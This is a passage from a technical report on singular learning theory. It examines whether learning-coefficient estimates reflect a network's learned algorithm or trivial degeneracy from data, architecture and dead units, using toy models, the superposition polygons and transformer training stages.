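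| Condition | Predicted drop in λ | Drop in the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, m = 4, d from 6 to 18 | 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| LayerNorm, m = 10, d = 12 | 5.0 | 3.68 ± 2.07 |
| RMSNorm, all sizes tested | 0 | about 0 |
| Inputs that sum to 1, no bias, m = 4 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Inputs that sum to 1, with bias, m = 4 | 2.0 | 2.26 |
| Inputs that sum to 1, LayerNorm after the layer, m = 4 | 2.0 (conjectured) | −0.92 ± 0.86 |

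The results for m = 4 support the theorem well, since the drop stays at about 2.0 while the input size d triples. These experiments used LayerNorm without the learned gain and shift. For the softmax experiments, Chun used Gaussian input vectors shifted so that their components sum to 1, because these vary more than real softmax outputs.

The method failed at m = 10. Some seeds gave a drop near 3 and others a drop of 7 to 8, so the median of 3.68 is not typical of either group. Chun attributes this to the sampler, which had not settled on a stable value.

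In the last row, the conjecture probably fails as well as the estimator. A softmax input makes m shifts of the layer's output possible. LayerNorm removes only a shift that is the same for all m outputs, so one direction is free, not the m that Chun's idea implies. That direction is also free with Gaussian inputs, so it cancels in the comparison. This count of flat directions predicts a drop of 0, and the estimate of −0.92 ± 0.86 is closer to 0 than to 2.

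Chun also placed the inputs on curved surfaces, with d = 5 and m = 4. A paraboloid, a hyperboloid and a saddle gave drops in λ of 0.10, 0.14 and −0.07, while a flat surface through the origin gave a drop of 2.11. Chun concludes that any curvature preserves λ for surfaces with one dimension fewer than the surrounding space. This fits the theorem, because such a curved surface spans every dimension of that space.

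The absolute values are harder to interpret. The estimate for Gaussian inputs was 12.045, but a 4-by-5 matrix without a bias has λ = 10, and the softmax experiment gave 10.38 for what appears to be the same set-up. With a bias, the exact values would be 12 for Gaussian inputs and 10 for the flat surface, close to the estimates of 12.045 and 9.939. Chun describes the layer as having no bias, so either the description is incomplete or the estimates are about 2 too high. The differences between conditions are right in both cases.

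There is little evidence so far that this degeneracy influences what a network learns. Chun suggested that the lower λ of the value matrix after LayerNorm might encourage attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Preliminary experiments on a small transformer showed no significant difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

### Data that hardly vary in some direction

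Real data rarely lie exactly on a flat surface. Chun modeled departures from flatness by adding a bump of height A to a flat surface. For any A above zero, the inputs span all five dimensions, so the exact λ is 2 higher than on the flat surface, but the LLC estimate rose gradually with A. With a wide bump that affected most of the data, the increase was 0.04 at A = 0.1, 0.60 at A = 0.5 and 1.77 at A = 2. With a narrow bump that few inputs fell on, the increase was only 0.10 at A = 1 and 0.33 at A = 2.

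The pattern follows from the derivation above. A change u in the weight on the fifth component raises the loss by u² times the average square of that component. With a narrow bump this average is tiny, so the weight can move a long way before the loss rises noticeably. A Bayesian learner would also treat the weight as free until the number of examples reaches roughly the inverse of that average.

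Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, develop a version of this argument for language models. They arrange the probabilities of token sequences in tables and decompose each table into patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified version of the data, the effective distribution. They prove, under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients respond to weak modes, that modes below a certain strength do not affect LLC estimates. An estimate for a language model therefore describes the loss landscape of the effective distribution. The threshold depends on the sampler's inverse temperature, a factor that multiplies the loss, so researchers can choose how much detail of the data to include.

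### Small datasets

A finite dataset creates additional degeneracy because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the examples in it. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) explicitly constructs flat directions of this kind for a network with n inputs, H hidden units and m outputs, and a dataset of k examples, where k is smaller than H.

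If the activities of k hidden units on the dataset's k examples form an invertible matrix, you can change all the weights of the other H − k units in any way, and exactly one adjustment to the outgoing weights of the k units will keep every output on the dataset the same. This gives (H − k)(m + n) flat directions. With 10 inputs, 20 hidden units, 5 outputs and 8 examples, that is 12 × 15 = 180 of the 300 weights.

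The total number of flat directions is larger still. The 8 examples fix only 8 × 5 = 40 output values, so at a typical solution the training loss constrains at most 40 directions, and λ computed from that loss is at most 20. The same network would have λ = 150 with enough varied data, no redundant units, and a smooth activation that has no rescaling symmetry, such as GELU.

Most datasets have far more examples than any one layer has units, so the construction by Zhao and colleagues does not apply to them directly. But the limit from counting output values can still matter. A classifier with 11 million weights, 50,000 training images and 10 outputs has at most 500,000 output values to fit, so at a typical solution λ for the training loss is at most 250,000, compared with a nominal value of 5.5 million. This limit does not apply to the population loss. A small λ in such a network may reflect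 the size of the dataset more than the algorithm the network has learned.

For the bounds for spare units in the previous section, Kurumadani similarly requires the different ways in which the units can change the function to be linearly independent under the data distribution. If the inputs take only a few distinct values, several of these changes coincide, so fewer distinct changes are available.

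### When does a symmetry of the data become a symmetry of the weights?

Data can also cause degeneracy without lying on a flat surface. *A simple sketch of the role data structure plays in loss landscape*, an online post, proposes that a symmetry of the data can become a symmetry of the weights. Suppose the true distribution stays the same when a transformation g acts on the input x. A network that fits the distribution perfectly must then give the same answer for gx as for x. If some change of its weights has the same effect as applying g to the input, that change also leaves the fitted distribution unchanged.

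The post illustrates this with exponential models, where the probability of x is proportional to exp(θ·T(x)), θ is the vector of weights, and T(x) is a fixed list of features. If applying g to x changes the features by a linear map, applying the transposed map to θ has the same effect on θ·T(x). According to the post, a continuous group of transformations lowers an upper bound on λ by a quarter of the group's dimension.

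This conclusion holds only if the symmetry moves the weights, which is the condition on orbits from earlier. If θ and θ′ give the same distribution, then (θ′ − θ)·T(x) is the same number for every x, so adding θ′ − θ to any weight setting leaves its distribution unchanged. That direction is flat for all data, symmetric or not. If the features contain no such redundancy, the symmetry leaves the solution where it is and there is no flat direction.

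A model of a two-dimensional bell curve with features x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² has three weights. A circular bell curve is symmetric under rotation, but exactly one setting of the weights fits it, and λ is 3/2, the same as for an elliptical one.

The same family of curves can be described with different weights, using two numbers a and b for how narrow the curve is along its two axes and an angle φ for the direction of the first axis. Rotating the input is now the same as changing φ. For an elliptical curve, all three weights matter and λ is still 3/2. For a circular curve, a must equal b, and λ falls to 1 because φ has no effect when the curve has no preferred direction. The symmetry of the data produces this flat direction only because of how the weights describe the curve.

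In this example λ falls by 1/2, twice the reduction of 1/4 given in the post. The post's figure comes from an upper bound on λ, in which each direction adds 1/4 if it has no first-order effect on the output and 1/2 otherwise. For the circular curve, two directions have a first-order effect and the third, φ, does not, so the bound is 5/4. The true value is lower because φ has no effect at any order.

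### Does the network have to learn the imitation?

If a network's first layer is fully connected with weight matrix W, replacing W with Wg has the same effect as applying the linear transformation g to the input, because W(gx) = (Wg)x. This holds for any g and at every weight setting. If the target function is unchanged by g, then Wg solves the task whenever W does. The network needs no special mechanism for this, so any resulting degeneracy comes from the task and the architecture, and we count it as trivial.

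These flat directions are not always additional to the ones from the architecture. For example, suppose two units each square a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of the squares. When the target is x₁² + x₂², rotating the input doesn't change the answer, and changing the first layer's weights can have the same effect as that rotation. But this change to the weights is equivalent to mixing the two units with each other by a rotation, which leaves the function unchanged for any target. λ is 3/2 for both the circular target and an elliptical one.

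In the other case, a network's features respond in the right way only after training. The post considers an exponential model whose features depend on a second set of weights. Two solutions could then give the same distribution while only one has features that change by a linear map when g acts on the input. The post argues that this solution has the lower upper bound on λ, so a Bayesian learner would favour it, which could explain why trained networks contain circuits that mirror symmetries in their data.

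If this happens, the degeneracy is learned in this report's sense. But a lower upper bound on λ does not prove that λ itself is lower, and the condition on orbits applies here too. The post contains no experiment and no example of a trained network. Beyond simple cases such as low-rank inputs, there is no general argument that a typical symmetry of real data has a matching change of weights.

### The same solutions on three datasets

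Keeping the weights fixed and changing the dataset shows the influence of the data more directly. *Patterning* does this with transformers that classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data exclude sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(". A network can therefore classify all the training data perfectly with either of two rules. The Nested rule checks the order, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the numbers. A network's answers on the excluded sequences show which rule it uses.

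The researchers measured how the LLC estimate at each type of solution responds when a single training example gets more weight. They then created two new datasets by adding more of the examples that seemed to affect one solution much more than the other:

- **Almost Nested** adds sequences that would be correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end.
- **Almost Equal** adds sequences whose two counts differ by one extra pair of opening or closing parentheses, mostly with the closing ones coming too early.

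Both rules reject all the added sequences, so they are equally accurate on them. The researchers estimated the LLC of 15 trained networks on all three datasets. On Almost Nested, the estimates rose substantially for networks that used the Nested rule and barely changed for those that used Equal-Count. On Almost Equal, the researchers expected higher estimates for Equal-Count networks, but the estimates fell for all networks, and most for the Nested ones. The researchers suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not be valid for changes this large.

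The weights did not change between these measurements, so each network ran the same algorithm on all three datasets, and the shifts in the LLC estimate came from the data alone. One plausible reason is that the added sequences test the network on cases where a small error in its weights would matter, and so constrain directions that the original data left nearly free. These shifts mean that a comparison of two algorithms' λ holds only for a particular dataset. On Almost Nested, the gap in λ between the two rules differs from the gap on the original data, although neither rule has become simpler or more complicated as a program.

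The researchers also trained 100 new networks on each dataset and measured how often they classified the excluded sequences according to the Nested rule. The average rate was 0.310 on the original data. On Almost Nested it fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks used Equal-Count. On Almost Equal it rose to 0.497. Both changes are in the direction expected from the LLC estimates if training, like a Bayesian learner, favours solutions with lower λ.

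This is good evidence that the data can determine which of two algorithms with equal loss a network learns, and that LLC estimates can help predict which one. It is weaker evidence that λ is the cause, because the added sequences also change the gradients throughout training, including early on, before a network has settled on either rule. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of λ.

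## What degeneracy does a learned algorithm cause?

In the experiment with parentheses, LLC estimates moved because the data changed, while each network's algorithm stayed the same. The correspondence claim instead requires that the computation a network has learned leaves some of its weights free. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways this can happen. The paper treats the freedom mainly as an obstacle, because weights that do nothing obscure the structure interpretability researchers want to see. Its measure of degeneracy compares a changed network's outputs with those of the trained network, so a change to the weights counts as free only if it preserves the outputs on every training example.

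### How a weight affects the output

The weight W_ij multiplies the activity f_j of unit j and adds the result to the input sum of unit i in the next layer. Let J_i be the sensitivity of the network's outputs to that input sum. Changing the weight by a small amount δ_ij then changes the outputs by δ_ij · J_i · f_j. The effects of several small changes add up, so a set of changes to one weight matrix has no first-order effect when

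Σ δ_ij · J_i(x) · f_j(x) = 0 for every input x

This can happen because the activities f_j depend on one another, because the sensitivities J_i do, or because several ReLU units switch on and off together.

### Dependent activations

A linear dependence among a layer's activations creates one flat direction for each unit in the next layer, just as inputs that span too few dimensions do. For example, if three units output a horizontal position, a vertical position and the sum of the two, each unit in the next layer can raise its weights on the two positions and lower its weight on the sum by the same amount without changing its output. With 20 units in the next layer, λ falls by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues think of a layer's independent activation directions as its elementary variables, so a network that computes with fewer variables has a lower λ.

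If the dependence is only approximate, changing these weights barely affects the loss, as with weights on data that hardly vary in some direction. Weight decay pushes them toward zero. If the network later receives inputs on which the dependence fails, it will barely respond to the new variation if these weights are small, but may respond unpredictably if they are large.

### Dependent gradients

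Suppose two linear units each have 10 incoming weights and a bias, and the rest of the network uses only the sum of their outputs. The sensitivities J₁ and J₂ are then equal on every input. Adding any 11 numbers to one unit's weights and bias and subtracting them from the other's leaves the sum unchanged, which gives 11 flat directions. Each dependence among the gradients that a layer receives therefore produces as many zero eigenvalues of the Hessian as each unit has incoming weights, counting the bias.

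These directions are not always completely flat. For example, suppose a unit squares its input sum and has 10 incoming weights of zero, a fixed outgoing weight of 1, and a target of zero. Its sensitivity is zero on every input, so all 10 weights pass the first-order test. But the loss rises as the fourth power of their size, and they add 10/4 = 2.5 to λ. Bushnaq and colleagues warn of this in general terms.

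They also state that a dependence among the gradients in a late layer always carries over to every earlier layer. This is true if the layers in between are linear and invertible, but it can fail with ReLU units. Suppose two ReLU units feed a linear layer that computes their sum and their difference, and the output uses only the sum. The linear layer then has dependent gradients, because the difference has no effect on the output. But if some inputs activate only the first ReLU unit and others only the second, the sensitivities of the two units are independent, and the earlier weights gain no freedom.

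### ReLU units that fire together

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU units synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. For example, let a and b be numbers between 1 and 2, let s be a flag that is 0 or 1, and consider the units

u₁ = ReLU(a + 3s − 3) and u₂ = ReLU(b + 3s − 3)

The two units implement a rule that outputs a and b when the flag is 1 and zeros when it is 0. Because the units switch together, you can change the first unit's incoming weights so that it outputs u₁ + c·u₂ for any small c, then adjust the second unit's outgoing weights to restore the network's output. You can do the same with the roles reversed, so there are two flat directions in addition to the two from rescaling.

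If the units' input sums are linearly independent, a block of k synchronized units has k² such directions, of which k are the usual rescalings. In the network with 320 parameters, four synchronized blocks of five units would have 4 × 25 = 100 flat directions instead of 20. If nothing else were redundant, λ would be 110, down from the baseline of 150. The limiting case is a layer without an activation function, where all units are on for every input. By this count, an extra linear layer adds weights without increasing the complexity.

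If two attention heads of width D have the same attention patterns on all the training data, they can exchange parts of the information they carry, which adds 2D² flat directions. For D = 64 that is 8,192, the same number that a single head already has from generic symmetries.

The flag example also contains a freedom that none of the three mechanisms covers. Whenever a unit is on, the flag equals 1, so raising the unit's weight on the flag by t and lowering its bias by t has no effect. Across the whole dataset, the activations are independent and so are the gradients. Only their products are dependent, because the unit is off on every input where the flag and the constant differ. Bushnaq and colleagues call their list a starting point and do not expect it to be complete.

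### Are modular networks more degenerate?

These mechanisms concern individual layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that modularity, a property of the whole algorithm, lowers λ. A modular network consists of parts that compute a lot internally and exchange little information with one another.

The argument depends on whether free directions interact. For example, at the origin of the loss a²b², changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it. Free directions in two modules that share no variables can't interact, so the modules' degeneracies add up. If the second module uses variables computed inside the first, changes to the first module are guaranteed to remain free only if they preserve those variables. Each shared variable therefore adds a constraint, so λ should rise with the number of shared variables.

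Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to connections of different strengths. At a loss tolerance of ε, they estimate that a connection of weight w counts as the fraction 1 − 2 log w / log ε of a connection of weight 1. With ε = 0.0001, a connection of weight 0.1 counts as half and one of weight 0.01 counts as zero. They propose searching for modules by dividing a network so that the connections between the parts, counted this way, have the smallest possible total.

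The argument has three weak points. One is that modularity alone frees no weights. Suppose half of the 20 units in the 320-parameter network read only inputs 1 to 5 and write only to outputs 1 and 2, and the other half handle the remaining inputs and outputs. The weights between the halves are zero, but they are not free, because changing them would change the function. If the inputs are normally distributed and all 20 units switch at different boundaries, λ is 150, the same as in a network without this division. Modularity can only help if the modules already contain degeneracy.

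The comparison also needs a non-modular network of the same size. You could regard any network as a single module whose insides can vary as long as its outputs stay the same. Dividing it into two modules constrains two sets of outputs, so the divided network does not obviously have more freedom.

The most serious gap is that the calculation holds the weights between the modules fixed. A small linear example shows how much this matters. A module passes three inputs through two linear units to three outputs, so it has 12 weights. Any invertible 2-by-2 matrix can mix the two units without changing the outputs, which gives 4 flat directions and λ = 4. If a second module with separate inputs reads one of the two units through a weight fixed at 1, only 2 of the 4 flat directions preserve that unit, so λ rises to 5, as the argument predicts.

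But the second module also has a weight of zero on the other unit. If both reading weights can change, they can compensate for any mixing, and all 4 flat directions return. With 14 weights, λ is (14 − 4)/2 = 5. If the modules exchange nothing, both reading weights are zero, and λ is again 5. The apparent advantage of the separated network came entirely from leaving out the two weights between the modules.

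Real networks may differ from the linear example, because a free change inside a module can alter a shared variable nonlinearly, and the weights that read the variable cannot undo that. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed the weights between modules and cannot confidently conclude that more modular networks have a lower λ. They claim that this holds when all else is equal, but the linear example suggests that even this claim needs further conditions.

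### The same mechanisms without an algorithm

Each of the three mechanisms can also arise from causes that have nothing to do with how the network solves its task.

| Mechanism | Cause in the learned algorithm | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent activations | The task needs few features | Inputs that span few dimensions; LayerNorm; dead units |
| Dependent gradients | Later layers use only some combinations | A softmax at the output; dead units; outgoing weights of zero |
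| Synchronized ReLU units | Several units share one condition | Units that are always on; a small dataset; rescaling of single units |

Activations can be dependent because the network has learned to compute only a few features, but also because its inputs span few dimensions, as in the previous section, or because training has collapsed the activations. A dead unit makes both the activations and the gradients dependent, because its activation and gradient are zero on every input.

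A language model ends with a softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score. The gradients with respect to the scores therefore always sum to zero. If the output matrix has 768 columns and shares no weights with other layers, this gives 768 flat directions at every weight setting, whatever the model has learned.

Synchronization can also be accidental. When inputs cluster far from zero, many units are on for every input, and these units form a synchronized block even if the network has learned no common condition. Two ReLU units with different boundaries are also synchronized whenever no training example falls between the boundaries, which is more likely with a small dataset. The generic rescaling symmetry also fits the definition, because every unit is synchronized with itself.

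Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks of 3 to 20 hidden units to copy a teacher network with 10 hidden units, so the size of the task was known. They kept only the directions in weight space with the largest effect on the outputs and counted how many they needed to reach a given accuracy. Each added unit brings 21 parameters, but it raised the count by 10.8 directions below the teacher's width and by only 1.7 above it. So about 19 of the 21 parameters in each surplus unit added almost nothing to the count, because the teacher's size limited how much there was to learn.

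This is strong evidence that capacity beyond what the task needs adds degeneracy. However, the count is not λ, and it depends on the chosen accuracy and on how the ReLU units are scaled.

The surplus lay mainly in combinations of weights spread over many units, not in weights or units that one could delete. Three standard pruning methods, which remove individual weights or whole units, kept more and more parameters as the networks grew past the teacher's width. Matveev and colleagues closed much of the gap by refitting the output weights after pruning. Counting dead and duplicate units can therefore miss a large part of the trivial degeneracy.

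On MNIST, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, from about 26,500 to 153,000, although the final accuracy barely changed. Each width had only one training run, and the accuracy threshold was at most 92 per cent, close to what a linear classifier achieves. Still, nobody knows in advance how many units MNIST requires, and here the count did not indicate that number.

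### Do learned and trivial degeneracy differ in geometry?

At a single solution on a single dataset, degeneracy from a learned algorithm differs from other degeneracy only in its cause. Whether a direction is free depends on the activations and sensitivities, regardless of what produced them. If two networks have the same activations and sensitivities on the same data, the same weight changes are free to first order in both.

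The earlier layer of 20 ReLU units had 40 flat directions because its 10 inputs span only 8 dimensions. In network A, these inputs are raw data that happen to span 8 dimensions. In network B, they come from a preceding layer that receives data spanning all 10 dimensions and has learned to discard two irrelevant combinations. If the same numbers reach the 20 units in both networks, the loss is the same function of the weights from this layer on, and λ restricted to those weights is 130 in both.

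The difference between A and B appears only when the data or weights change. If the raw data begin to vary in all 10 dimensions, the 40 flat directions disappear in A but remain in B as long as its earlier layer keeps discarding the same two combinations. Identifying the cause therefore requires knowing what would happen on other data or at other weights, which λ at one point does not measure. Similarly, generic symmetries are identified by their existence at every weight setting.

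We cannot tell learned degeneracy from trivial degeneracy by checking whether a direction is exactly flat or higher-order. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) shows how to measure the order of a direction from the Fisher information matrix near a solution. If the loss rises as t^(2k) with distance t, the corresponding entry of the matrix shrinks as t^(2(k−1)), and the direction adds 1/(2k) to λ. In Graziani's network with one idle unit and activation z^r, the order k at zero incoming weight is r, which the programmer chose. A query-key block that has learned a low-rank comparison also has higher-order directions.

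The distinction is also not always sharp. If a task needs only 8 features and the inputs span only 8 dimensions, either fact alone would make the activations dependent, so there is no unique answer to which one caused the degeneracy.

### From counting free directions to comparing inputs

Counting free directions does not identify their cause, so researchers have tried to remove the redundant ones or to examine which inputs constrain which weights. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis, a set of axes for each layer's activations. It drops directions in which the activations do not vary or that have no effect on the output, and it orders the rest by their effect. Shirodkar notes that this removes the degeneracy caused by dependent activations and gradients but not the degeneracy caused by synchronized ReLU units.

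The follow-up paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a variant in which the axes reflect each layer's effect on the next. The variant isolated the relevant features in a modular addition network and a CIFAR-10 image network. In two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT-2 small, the features still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing axes. Removing known degeneracy was not enough to expose the structure of either language model. One possible reason is that such models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own axis.

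Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, instead compare pairs of inputs. They sample many low-loss weight settings near a trained network and record how the loss on each input varies. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. If the network handles them with independent mechanisms on separate weights, their losses should in theory have zero covariance. A weight change that affects no output adds nothing to any covariance, so trivial flat directions do not directly create false similarities. They may still have an indirect effect, because the sampling region is a ball in weight space and rescaling a ReLU unit changes how sensitive the network is to weight changes within that ball.

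Adam and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer transformer that performs addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. This fits the theory, but they say they do not understand the network well enough to confirm that its mechanisms are independent. In an image classifier, the same measure grouped pictures in a way that resembled a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts, with animals separate from objects and dogs in their own cluster. The grouping was absent before training, so the architecture and the images alone do not produce it.

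The freedom to change weights without changing the output can also vary from input to input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) defines a mechanism as a vector in weight space and gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that vector from the weights changes the output only on inputs that use the fact. The loss over the whole dataset is therefore not flat in this direction, so the direction lowers λ little or not at all, but we can still learn something about the algorithm from which inputs use it.

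Braun and colleagues' method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, using as few components as possible on each input and keeping each component simple. The weights of a dead unit would also have to go into some component, but the network would not need that component on any input, which would separate this trivial degeneracy from the working parts. In three toy models, the method recovered the known mechanisms up to a small error.

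The answer is less settled for language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a later version of parameter decomposition and checks whether different random seeds give the same components. The components agreed much less well across seeds than the features of transcoders (sparse models that imitate a network's layers) trained with their usual objective. The paper expresses doubt that a single correct decomposition can account for how much degeneracy neural networks have. If several decompositions explain the same weights equally well, even complete knowledge of which inputs use which weights might not identify a single algorithm.

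## Has trivial degeneracy shaped published learning-coefficient results?

Learned and trivial degeneracy look the same at a single solution, so a published λ or LLC estimate does not distinguish between them. Several well-known results compare solutions that differ both in what the network computes and in how many of its weights are idle. The clearest case is a very small network for which researchers have calculated λ exactly.

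### Five or six features in a plane

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. Their network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its output for an input x is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2-by-6 weight matrix and b contains six biases. In each example, one of the six inputs, chosen at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

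Each feature has a column of W, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the 6-gon solution, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth has length zero. The learning coefficient λ is 8.5 for the 6-gon and 7 for the 5-gon.

The 6-gon network has 12 weights and 6 biases, 18 parameters in total. Rotating all the arrows together leaves WᵀW unchanged, which gives one flat direction. The loss rises quadratically in the other 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. More generally, when all c features of a network are corners of the polygon, λ is (3c − 1)/2, which Chen and colleagues derived for c from 5 to 8.

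In the 5-gon, the sixth feature has three parameters, the two components of its arrow and its bias. The bias is negative, so the sixth output is zero on every input as long as the arrow is short. The other outputs have biases of −0.28 and arrows of length 1.17, so they stay off when the sixth feature is active if its arrow is shorter than about 0.24. All three parameters can therefore change freely, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7. A network with only five features and 15 parameters has the same λ at its 5-gon. The sixth output is dead in the sense we used for hidden units.

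### Is the gap of 1.5 structure or unused capacity?

The 5-gon and the 6-gon compute different functions. The 5-gon ignores the sixth feature, which is why it has three free parameters. In that sense the extra degeneracy comes from what the network has learned. The sixth output also differs from a spare unit in a network wider than its task requires, because using the sixth output would lower the loss.

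But the gap does not reflect the change from a pentagon to a hexagon. A third solution, the 5⁺-gon, shows this most clearly. It has the same five arrows as the 5-gon and no arrow for the sixth feature, and differs only in its sixth bias, which is exactly 1/12. The sixth feature is active in one example out of six, with an average value of 1/2 when active, so its mean over the data is 1/12. The sixth output equals this mean for every input.

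| Solution | Sixth arrow | Sixth bias | Flat directions | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Zero, but free to move | Any negative value | 4 | 7 | 0.069 |
| 5⁺-gon | Must be zero | 1/12 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| 6-gon | Corner of the hexagon | −0.62 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.048 |

At the 5⁺-gon, changing the bias or lengthening the arrow raises the loss, so all three parameters are constrained. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon, although it has directions for only five features. The difference of 1.5 therefore reflects whether the sixth output is dead, not whether the network represents the sixth feature in the plane.

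Chen and colleagues themselves explain the differences in λ this way. They also describe 4-gons with a "dead neuron", a corner whose bias is so negative that its output never switches on. If two neighbouring corners are dead, a quarter of the plane is dead, and the arrows of the remaining features can move around inside it. These solutions take less information to specify, which is why their λ is low.

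Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent moved from solutions with high loss and a low LLC estimate to solutions with lower loss and a higher estimate. One observed sequence ends with a step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, where λ rises by 1.5 only because the dead sixth output starts giving a constant. At least part of the rise in complexity during training therefore comes from dead outputs coming into use.

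The free parameters still influence which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. The 6-gon's loss is lower than the 5-gon's by 0.02055 per example, but its higher λ adds a penalty of 1.5 log n, and its longer weights, which have lower prior density, add 2.75. The penalties equal the total loss advantage at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. If both had the same λ, the switch would come at about 134 by the same equation. The 5-gon's dead output therefore delays the switch considerably, even though it gives no information about how the other five features are arranged.

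This study has good controls. All the solutions share an architecture and a data distribution, and Chen and colleagues removed rotation and feature reordering before counting. The λ values for the three solutions in the table were derived mathematically, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

### Stages in the training of transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied LLC estimates to networks whose algorithms nobody knew in advance. They trained two transformers, estimated the LLC at many points during training, and marked a boundary between two stages wherever the curve of estimates levelled off. They then looked for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

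One transformer is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other has about 50,000 weights and solves linear regression problems in context. Each problem has a hidden vector t, and the network sees pairs (x, y) where y is t·x plus noise. To predict y for a new x, it must infer t from the earlier pairs.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Language model predicts the next token from the current one |
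| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 (LLC estimate falls) | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue repeated patterns develop |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Regression model predicts zero, whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the context |
| LR3 (LLC estimate falls) | 40,000–126,000 | Does worse on unusually large inputs; normalization weights collapse |
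| LR4 (LLC estimate falls) | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse continues and spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also has a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant changes. The previous-token heads and the pattern-continuing heads together form an induction circuit. When a token appears a second time, the circuit predicts the token that followed it the first time.

Five runs of the regression model with different random seeds all showed the same five stages, and five runs of the language model all showed the first four. For the regression model, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of its eigenvalues showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. The checkpoints of a run share an architecture and a data distribution, so the effects of generic symmetries mostly cancel when we compare checkpoints.

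### What collapses in LR3 and LR4?

The regression model passes a vector of 64 components from layer to layer. At the end, a normalization layer multiplies each component by a learned gain and adds a learned shift, and an output layer combines the components into a prediction. During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of these gains shrink to zero, along with the corresponding output weights, so the prediction ends up depending on only a handful of the 64 components. Hoogland and colleagues used neither weight decay nor dropout, so the collapse must come from the training process itself.

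They conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC estimate. When a gain is zero, the matching output weight affects the prediction only through the shift. If the shift is also zero, the output weight can take any value without changing the prediction.

This argument treats the gain as fixed at zero, but the gain is a weight that can change. Consider one component with gain γ and output weight u. Its contribution to the prediction is proportional to uγ, so the loss is (uγ − w)², up to a constant factor, where w is the best value of the product. If w is not zero, λ is 1/2. If w is zero, the loss is u²γ², the crossing a²b² from the first section, and λ is still 1/2. The shift makes no difference, because the output layer's bias can compensate for it. So when a gain and its output weight both collapse, their contribution to λ does not fall.

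The reduction has to come from earlier layers. Each layer has weights that write to a particular component of the vector. If no later layer reads that component, changing these weights affects the prediction only slightly, through normalization, which uses the mean and spread of all 64 components. An LLC estimate could also fall by more than λ does, because the crossing has multiplicity 2, which adds a logarithmic factor that increases the low-loss volume at any finite tolerance.

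Other parts of the regression model also collapse. Late in LR2, the embedding, which turns each input into a vector, almost loses one of its five dimensions, so x and y share the same four. Just after the embedding, the weakest dimension accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance, and each of the others for about 24 per cent. The position vectors collapse similarly, and some attention heads settle into fixed patterns that don't depend on the input's content.

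Hoogland and colleagues note that losing a dimension would free weights in the next layer, as happens when inputs span fewer dimensions. But the embedding doesn't lose the dimension completely, and a normalization layer lies between it and the later layers, so Hoogland and colleagues leave open how much the collapse lowers λ.

They are also cautious about the explanation as a whole and call their arguments suggestive. The arguments require weights that are exactly zero in the limit of infinite data, other causes may contribute to the falling estimates, and no theory links Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent closely enough to show that degeneracy drives the collapse.

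LR3 and LR4 also involve more than tidying up unused weights, because the function the network computes changes during these stages. The network improves on typical inputs and gets worse on unusually large ones. Part of the fall in the LLC could reflect a simpler algorithm specialized to the training data, and part could reflect idle capacity that doesn't affect the computation. The researchers did not repeat the LLC estimates with the collapsed weights removed or held fixed, a control that could separate the two.

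### The language model

The fall in LM3 has no comparable explanation. Hoogland and colleagues report no collapsing weights for this stage and suggest that the interaction between attention heads may be responsible. They also trained a one-layer language model, whose LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, but they did not investigate that fall closely. The induction circuit in the larger model needs heads in two layers, so it cannot explain the fall in the one-layer model. This weakens the case for linking the similar fall in LM3 to the circuit, although the two falls may have different causes.

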